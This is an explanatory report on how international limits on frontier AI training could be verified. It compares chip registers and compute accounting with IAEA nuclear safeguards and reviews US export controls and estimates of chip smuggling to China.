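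Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages or break into the developer's computers. This could produce the best evidence, such as the training code and a log of how much computation the run has used. These methods work at sites of any size, but only if the agency knows whom to target. Chips in a single building exchange data over cables inside it, so an outside eavesdropper would learn very little from the run itself. Training spread over many small sites, the subject of MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), would need traffic between them. But an agency that can see only a large volume of encrypted data might not be able to tell training from a bank's backups.

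Agencies may not yet be doing enough to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that they develop and use ways to do this.

### Too many suspects

Many lawful sites share some of these features, so even an accurate test would produce false alarms. Suppose a country has 5,000 sites that draw over 40 MW, and one of them is secretly training a forbidden model. A test that flags a guilty site 95% of the time and an innocent one 2% of the time would flag about 100 innocent sites, so each flagged site would have only about a 1% chance of being the guilty one.

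If the agency then applies a second test of the same quality to the flagged sites, about two innocent ones remain, and the chance that a flagged site is guilty rises to 31%. After a third test it is about 95%. But each added test makes the agency more likely to miss the project, and all three flag a guilty site only 86% of the time. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. A competent violator would try to make them fail together by using a cover that explains all the evidence, such as a real cloud-computing business whose power use, chip purchases and staff all look normal.

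### The AI Futures Project's estimate

Cooperation between governments would improve these odds. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could check compliance with many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some agreements would require large investments in equipment. The most detailed attempt to estimate what might still go undetected is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause new training, declare their chips and allow mutual inspections.

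The scenario depends heavily on sales records. In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) explains that companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are the first to declare them. Within a year, the governments account for the chips of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Half of the missing chips turn up in data centres that analysts find on satellite images. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward. Such a count could work because, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare.

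By the end of that year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. The often-repeated figure that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips comes from *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander wrote parts of the scenario but is not one of its six credited authors. The project's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate assumes that the American government carries out the policies competently.

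If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's stock, the whole stock is 280 million, and a hidden 1.5% could be 4.2 million, or 140 times our example. Working together at 40% of their maximum speed, those chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 17 hours. Finding 98.5% of all chips therefore can't rule out a secret run that today's laws would cover. It could only ensure that a secret project stayed far smaller than the open ones.

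The AI Futures Project thinks that would be enough to make a covert project very slow, because researchers need computing power to test ideas and train models. Alexander reports that, by its calculation, a project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. The scenario also steers open research towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because a secret project could copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

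A covert project's speed would depend on how strongly progress responds to compute. The Chinese covert project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research, so the project has about 1/200 of the world's research compute. In the scenario's open race, the last stretch to superintelligence takes roughly a year. The covert project would need 200 years if speed were proportional to compute, ten years if speed grew roughly as compute to the power 0.43, and about five years if the power were 0.3. The comparison is crude because the two projects wouldn't start from the same point, but it shows that a modest change in the assumed power can halve the estimate. A new training method that needed far less compute could shorten the time further.

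A slow project also gives intelligence services more time to find it. If secret AI projects were discovered at the same rate as secret nuclear programmes, the chance of discovery over ten years would be 75%. The scenario gives higher odds. It rates detection of a project this size as very likely and expresses very high confidence that none would remain by 2040. But that greater confidence relies on inventions such as better lie detectors, and its confidence is lower without them.

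The day after publication, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, wrote that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remained substantially uncertain. Larsen thought further work could improve the analysis considerably. According to Hamamoto, the team puts the odds of anything like its plan happening at between 3% and 15%. Without such a deal, an intelligence service would lack most of the declarations and all of the inspections on which the estimates rest.

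### Compared with a secret enrichment plant

A training site uses vastly more power than a small uranium enrichment plant. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one simple bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort, and modern centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours for each. A plant that did this in a year would draw, on average,

5,000 × 50 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 29 kW.

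Older centrifuges might need several times more power, but even ten times more would be under 1% of what our 30,000 chips draw. The table compares the two. We estimated the training site's floor area by scaling down the figures for Ajman, and the staff numbers are rough guesses.

| | Training site with 30,000 H100s | Enrichment plant for one bomb a year |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 42,000 square metres if built like Ajman | A hall that could fit inside a mountain |
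| Power | 42 MW | Well under 1 MW |
| Staff | Hundreds to build it, perhaps dozens who know its purpose | Probably hundreds, including rare specialists |
| Physical traces | Heat, cooling equipment, power lines | Uranium particles, uranium supplies, centrifuge parts |
| Time | 18 to 30 months to build a typical data centre, then about three months to train | Usually several years |
| Innocent lookalikes | Many data centres and factories | A small number of civilian nuclear plants |

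A training site is easier to notice than an enrichment plant because of its size, power use and heat. But the plant is easier to recognise, since hardly anyone has an innocent reason to own thousands of centrifuges, and it takes longer to produce what the violator wants.

Once the work is finished, AI training is even harder to detect than uranium enrichment. Somebody must store and guard enriched uranium, and particles of it can cling to a building's surfaces for years. A finished model fits on a few hard drives. Its owner can erase the training records and put the chips to work for ordinary customers the same day, so an inspector who arrives a week later may find only a normal data centre.

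## Accounting for uranium and accounting for chips

Because a finished training run leaves so little evidence, inspectors need to be in place before it starts. The IAEA has applied this principle to nuclear material for more than half a century. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each country declares what it has, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration, as auditors check a company's books against the stock in its warehouse.

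### How the IAEA checks the books

A country describes each nuclear facility to the IAEA, starting when it decides to build it, and lists the uranium and plutonium inside. Each facility has one or more zones, called material balance areas, where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. Staff record each transfer, and the government sends the accounts to the IAEA.

Some nuclear material, such as fuel rods, comes as separate items that staff can count. The uranium gas in an enrichment plant and plutonium dissolved in acid come in bulk, so staff have to weigh, sample and analyse them. Inspectors check the staff's figures with their own radiation detectors and send samples to the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria.

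Usually once a year, the operator measures everything in the zone and compares the result with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should then hold 1,020 kg. If staff find only 1,015 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 5 kg. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms, the MUF should be zero where staff count separate items, and any other result needs investigating. In a bulk plant, some difference is normal because no measurement is exact, so inspectors must judge whether measurement error could explain the missing 5 kg.

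Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal is a loop of wire or optical fibre with markings that are hard to copy. It shows whether somebody has opened a container but doesn't prevent them from doing so. Electronic seals also log each opening. If a seal is intact, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement of what is inside. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

During a visit, inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports, measure a sample of the material, and check the seals and camera recordings. They look for dummy fuel rods and for material the operator has borrowed from another plant for the day. They also collect particles from surfaces, which can reveal what a plant has been enriching. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who thought this sampling had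 dramatically improved the chance of catching a declared plant that secretly made highly enriched uranium.

Finally, the agency draws a conclusion about each country every year. It can say that it found no sign of diversion, but acknowledges that it cannot provide absolute assurance.

### How much material matters, and how soon

The agency plans its inspections around the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235.

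The IAEA also estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into weapon parts, and sets goals for how soon inspectors should notice a diversion. The goals below, from its *Safeguards Glossary* (2001), apply where the agency has not yet concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
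|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These figures partly reflect the IAEA's limited budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Adopting the 4 kg figure would require the agency to inspect about twice as often, and Moore calls the agency chronically underfunded. Cochran wanted to cut the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about one-eighth.

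Cochran also objected to the one-month goal. He estimated that Los Alamos took nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. A state could therefore finish its weapon parts before inspectors noticed any missing material. Even prompt detection would leave too little time for diplomacy to stop the state.

At the largest plants, ordinary measurement error exceeds a significant quantity. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2% in the accounts of an enrichment plant and 1% in those of a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. A large reprocessing plant handles about 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing some 8,000 kg of plutonium. The standard error for its plutonium is therefore 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

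A loss has to be larger still before a statistical test will reliably detect it. The agency accepts a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and counts a 90% chance of detection as high. If the errors follow a bell curve, these limits correspond to 1.64 and 1.28 standard errors. A single yearly balance would then reliably detect only a loss of at least

(1.64 + 1.28) × 80 kg ≈ 234 kg,

enough for 29 bombs by the agency's own measure. More frequent balances, cameras and seals narrow this gap, and few countries have such plants. Still, Cochran estimated that a state with a large one could remove a significant quantity in about a month without detection.

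### How Iraq passed its inspections

Iraq evaded the safeguards of the 1980s without having to falsify any of these measurements. It was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared material where it was supposed to be.

Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors did not visit. They built calutrons, which use large magnets to separate the forms of uranium. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned it as inefficient. Iraq began installing calutrons at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and prepared a second plant at Ash Sharqat, without declaring either site. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor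 fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. The war of early 1991 interrupted both efforts.

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights there. In June 1991 a team caught up with lorries carrying calutron parts and photographed them while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme within weeks.

Inspectors had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct, meaning that everything on the list was there, but not that the list was complete. Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, but in practice inspectors inspected only what Iraq had declared.

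In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. It led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, the template for a further agreement that each country can choose to accept. Countries that accept it must also report their uranium mines, their manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at the site.

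Even with these powers, the agency often can't confirm that a state has declared all its nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded that 75 of the 137 states with the protocol in force had kept *all* their nuclear material in peaceful use. For another 61, it could say this only of declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. It also vouched only for declared material in 31 states without the protocol, so 92 states in all received the kind of assurance that the agency could have given about Iraq in 1989.

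### What inspectors can see in Iran now

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and it has not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors visited only the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026.

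Iran's last verified stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). By November they hadn't seen it for 17 months. Britain, France, Germany and the United States told the board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge. If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure the uranium again, and anything missing could be under rubble or in a secret plant.

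IAEA inspectors have also never seen one enrichment plant that Iran has declared. Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The plant is at Isfahan, but the agency does not know exactly where, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

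In June 2026, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending their war, and the agency expected to resume inspections, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. But Tehran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In November, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and said it would resume its obligations when legal and practical conditions allowed.

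The four Western governments say no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. The agency has the instruments and staff, and says it could restart inspections at short notice, but it can't do so without Iran's permission.

### A register of AI chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose starting AI verification by counting chips. They prefer this to searching for data centres because secret sites may be hard to find, several sites can train one model together, and chips come from a narrow supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

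The register would start at the factory, where defective chips would complicate the count. Suppose a factory makes a million chips a year and 80% of them work, but it reports that only 77% do. It could hide 30,000 good chips among the rejects. Inspectors would need to test a sample of the rejects and watch workers destroy the rest.

The registrar would then record each working chip by its serial number. If the seller and the buyer both reported every sale, the registrar could look for chips that had left the seller but never reached the buyer. The IAEA already matches shipments of uranium with receipts in this way. At the data centre, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

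Inspectors wouldn't have to look at every chip. Suppose 1.5% of the chips on a large register have gone missing. An inspector who asks to see *n* chips at random has a

1 − 0.985^*n*

chance of finding that at least one is gone. This passes 90% when *n* is 153, whether the register lists a hundred thousand chips or ten million. One missing chip could be a clerical error, but it would justify a fuller count. Inspectors would have to read the serial numbers and visit several sites at once, or an operator might move the same chips from one site to the next.

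New chips could also help prove their location. A chip would answer a coded message from a server at a known location, and the server would time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 km away. This would spare the owner a visit and need not reveal the chip's exact address. But each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

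Inspectors who sample the register can't find a chip that was never on it, so they would face the same problem as in Iraq. Chips sold before the register existed are the most likely to be missing, since even the AI Futures Project's estimate leaves 1.5% of them untraced.

An AI treaty could borrow from the Additional Protocol and give inspectors access, at a day's notice, to any building with a large power supply. An operator would struggle to empty the building in time. Ordinary eight-chip servers weigh about 130 kg each, so those holding 30,000 H100s would weigh nearly 500 tonnes. Even if the operator removed them, the power and cooling equipment would remain.

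### Checking what the chips do

Unlike a fuel rod, a chip can be used to train a forbidden model without being moved, so inspectors need to know what the declared chips are working on. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and the chip-hours it took. Inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can, partly by rerunning parts of the declared jobs. They then check whether the remaining chip-hours would have been enough for a forbidden run.

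Take a data centre with 10,000 H100s. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can't explain 2% of these, or 144,000 hours, the unexplained work could amount to

144,000 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is far below California's threshold of 10^26. But it is a fifth of the 10^24 at which MIRI's proposal would ban training, so a cheater could reach that limit in five months.

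*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check such claims, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. The paper calls them layers because each could catch a violation that the others missed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of the programs it runs | Rival states may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing | Needs research, though basic versions are common |
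| Network taps | Devices on the cables between chips compare the traffic with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate the total work, and trusted computers repeat some of it | Operators may disguise a job | Needs research and new secure computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get a protected way to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Usable with little preparation |
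| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence | Usable now, perhaps without the other side's consent |

Baker and colleagues argue that a complete version of any layer could verify compliance on its own. Using several would reduce the chance of missing a violation. If each layer missed 30% of violations, and the layers failed independently, all six together would miss only 0.07%. The three that rely on people would together miss 2.7%.

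Those three probably wouldn't fail independently, however. A small, loyal team that kept its secret from colleagues would be harder for any of them to catch, because fewer people could inform on it, contradict one another or be recruited as spies. The chip features, taps and sensors would matter most against such a team, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. They call for more research money, pilot programmes and contests in which experts try to defeat the equipment.

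Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they describe need years of research, but they identify two possible shortcuts. One is a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, take snapshots of its memory and compare them with the declared job. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Their other shortcut is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal connections but a very slow one to everything else. This would hardly affect a chatbot, since 100,000 fragments of text a second take up less than a megabyte. In ordinary training, though, groups must share their corrections to the model after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, those corrections take up 200 gigabytes. Sending them at one megabyte a second would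 take more than two days, and a large run has many thousands of steps. The main threat to this idea is training methods that exchange data less often or compress it.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 Oxford report, is more optimistic, since it holds that many agreements would need no speculative technology. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because even though power meters are not speculative, someone still has to build one that both the United States and China would trust inside their most valuable data centres. And on-site inspectors can make up for some missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart emphasise, if governments accept the risk to their companies' secrets.

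Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Breaking MIRI's proposed ceiling would take only about 320 chips for 90 days. A regime that worked well against frontier training could therefore miss violations of MIRI's stricter limit.

### What 30,000 missing chips could do

Suppose a country has the equivalent of 2 million H100s and inspectors cannot account for 1.5% of them. That leaves 30,000 chips, as many as in the earlier example of a hidden 42 MW site. They would reach 10^26 FLOP in

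10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days.

As a percentage, this gap is larger than the error the IAEA expects even at a reprocessing plant. But the gap's importance also depends on what quantity of the material is dangerous. One could define a significant quantity of chips as the number that could perform the forbidden amount of training computation within a year. That would be about 7,900 H100s for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and about 79 for 10^24.

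| | Significant quantity | Gap in the accounts | Gap in significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reprocessing plant | 8 kg of plutonium | 80 kg (1% of a year's throughput) | 10 |
| Chip register, limit of 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 H100s | 30,000 H100s (1.5% of stock) | About 4 |
| Chip register, limit of 10^24 FLOP | 79 H100s | 30,000 H100s (1.5% of stock) | About 380 |

By this measure, a register with 1.5% of chips missing would do somewhat better at enforcing the higher limit than yearly accounts do at reprocessing plants, the hardest kind of nuclear plant to account for, but it would be useless for enforcing the lower limit. To keep the gap below one significant quantity under the lower limit, no more than one chip in 25,000 could be missing. The comparison also makes the register look better than it is, because reprocessing plants are rare, while every country with many chips could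 have a gap like this.

Chips that inspectors have counted could cause a larger error. Inspectors can count chips exactly, but they can only estimate how much computation the chips have done, much as they can only estimate the plutonium in a tank. If they think the 2 million chips are running at 40% of their maximum speed when they are actually running at 42%, they miss 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. An operator who could gather the missed computation into one run would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Miller warned of a similar problem at enrichment plants, where an operator could understate the plant's capacity and use the surplus to enrich undeclared uranium after the monthly inspection.

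A state could also abandon concealment and use all its declared chips for a prohibited training run. Two million H100s would take about 35 hours to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a tenth of them would take two weeks. The IAEA's shortest detection goal, one month, would be too slow in either case. Monitoring of large data centres would have to be continuous, and someone would have to be ready to act on an alarm within hours.

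### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips are in some ways easier to track than uranium. They come in whole units that can be counted, while the amount of uranium in a plant's tanks and pipes is uncertain. Many countries have uranium in the ground, and a state with enough engineers can build its own centrifuges, as Iran did. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and they depend on equipment that few others can supply. A state that wanted a hidden supply of new chips would have to divert them from a known factory or build a secret one, and building a secret factory would be a far bigger project than Iraq's calutrons.

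Chips are only the tools and, unlike an enrichment plant, they keep no physical trace of what they were used to make. The only lasting evidence of a training run might be a log that a tamper-proof device recorded during it, so the unfinished research on such devices is more urgent than anything comparable in nuclear safeguards.

Nuclear inspectors can also help to undo a violation. After South Africa gave up its bombs, the IAEA could compare the country's remaining highly enriched uranium with its production records. A government that confessed to a secret training run could hand over its chips and delete the model in front of inspectors, but the inspectors could not confirm that it had kept no copy.

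## Export controls and how much they leak

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so the governments with power over those companies can try to decide who gets the chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used that power mainly to keep the best chips from China. Its rules are meant to preserve an American lead and do not limit how large a model anyone may train, but they are still the closest thing to a working control on frontier training.

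### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. Its rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because American companies design them and the factories use American technology.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mostly on its performance. Since October 2023 BIS has multiplied the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. A score of 4,800 or more triggers the strictest rules, and some weaker chips need licences too. With 16-bit numbers, three Nvidia chips score as follows:

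A100 (2020): 312 × 16 ≈ 5,000

H100 (2022): 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

H20 (made for China): 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400

The first version of the rule, from October 2022, applied only to fast chips that also exchanged data with each other very quickly. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 120,000 of each before BIS closed the gap a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is better at running finished models than at training them. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s.

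BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence even for goods that others can buy freely. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, has been on it since 2019. After a sale, BIS officers can carry out an end-use check, visiting the buyer to see whether it still has the goods and is using them as promised. The Justice Department can prosecute only those who break the rules wilfully. BIS can fine a company for a violation it did not know about, but is reportedly reluctant to. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue that exporters therefore have little reason to find out more about their customers than the law requires.

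BIS is small for this job. In mid-2025 its annual budget was $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million. The largest smuggling case so far involves servers worth $2.5 billion, about 13 times the $191 million budget. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and in May 2024 it reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on staff. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly restrict what it can investigate inside China.

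### How many chips got through

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of the computing power inside China and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI reached it by estimating the smuggled total in two ways.

The first method follows chips as they leave the lawful supply chain. Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave an estimate of about 530,000.

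The second method starts from the black market in China. Reporters had found dozens of dealers and asked some of them how much they sold. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each typically selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers and got a total of about 700,000 chips. It then averaged simulated results from the two methods, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities.

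The first method depends mostly on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light:

smuggled chips = detected chips that reached China ÷ detection rate.

Assuming 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, the total smuggled is about 160,000 if investigators and journalists have found 80% of all smuggling, 520,000 if they have found 25%, and 1.3 million if they have found 10%. Epoch AI uses 25% as its middle value and 10% to 80% as its range, although a footnote puts the top at 60%. It based the middle value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities catch about a quarter and a third of cases, respectively. The true rate for chip smuggling could well be lower, because those authorities can demand records from the people they suspect, while many chip smugglers live outside American jurisdiction.

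Two earlier estimates gave smaller totals. One was by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

| Estimate | Smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled in 2025 | Total by end of 2025 | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 chips | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100-equivalents | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
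| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest chips, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI used their method of counting dealers.

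All of these estimates can also shift with a single news story. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, which raised it to 312,000. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist saw a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, but their later estimate for that year was eleven times that number.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. One involves Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun over a scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They allege that the group bought through an intermediary that hid the real customers, and showed auditors dummy equipment after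 the real servers had left, which would have defeated an inspection that only counted machines.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. They accuse Shao of financing purchases for Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, and coordinating shipments to China, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Shao is also a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Megaspeed. Supermicro blames "three rogue individuals", and Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

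Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it audited the company in late 2025, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia listed eight data centre operators as visited, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. If that is right, Epoch AI's list of allegations shrinks by more than a third, although its model allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed had smuggled nothing.

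Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (eNCA, 2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion*. But the first indictment to accuse it of diverting chips came about two years after the investigation began, and a developer could have carried out several frontier training runs, one after another, in that time.

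Smaller cases show how little appears in public records. In September 2026 C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case, but C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low. It also found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Ownership can be unclear in America too. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November that both companies had Chinese owners.

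### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent the best American chips in other countries and use them over the internet instead of smuggling them. Grunewald explains that this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies on this basis.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents by renting chips abroad. That is more than they had from any other source. About 900,000 came from Chinese chip designers, 460,000 from legal imports and 450,000 from smuggling. The rental estimate is the least certain of the four, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The customer's distance from the rented chips matters little for training, because the chips mostly exchange data inside their own building. ChinaTalk nevertheless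 doubts that they are much use for large training runs, citing delays over long distances.

Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. Two weeks later, eNCA reported that the restrictions had largely cut Chinese AI developers off from newer chips.

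It is too soon to know whether the rule will last or how companies will get around it. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, had warned that tighter limits on renting could push customers back towards smuggling. Customers could also split a large job into many small rentals. If a job could run on ten clusters, regulators might have to set their reporting threshold ten times lower, and would then monitor many universities and small companies that had done nothing wrong.

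### Changes of mind in Washington and Beijing

The US government has loosened its rules about as readily as it has tightened them. It halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power and scores far above the threshold.

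BIS put that decision into effect on 13 January 2026. Officials had refused almost all such requests but would now consider each on its merits. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers. Exporters had to identify the final users and prevent resale, and the chips had to pass through an American laboratory so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. In *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, estimated the cap at about 890,000 chips and judged that nobody outside China could verify who used them or for what.

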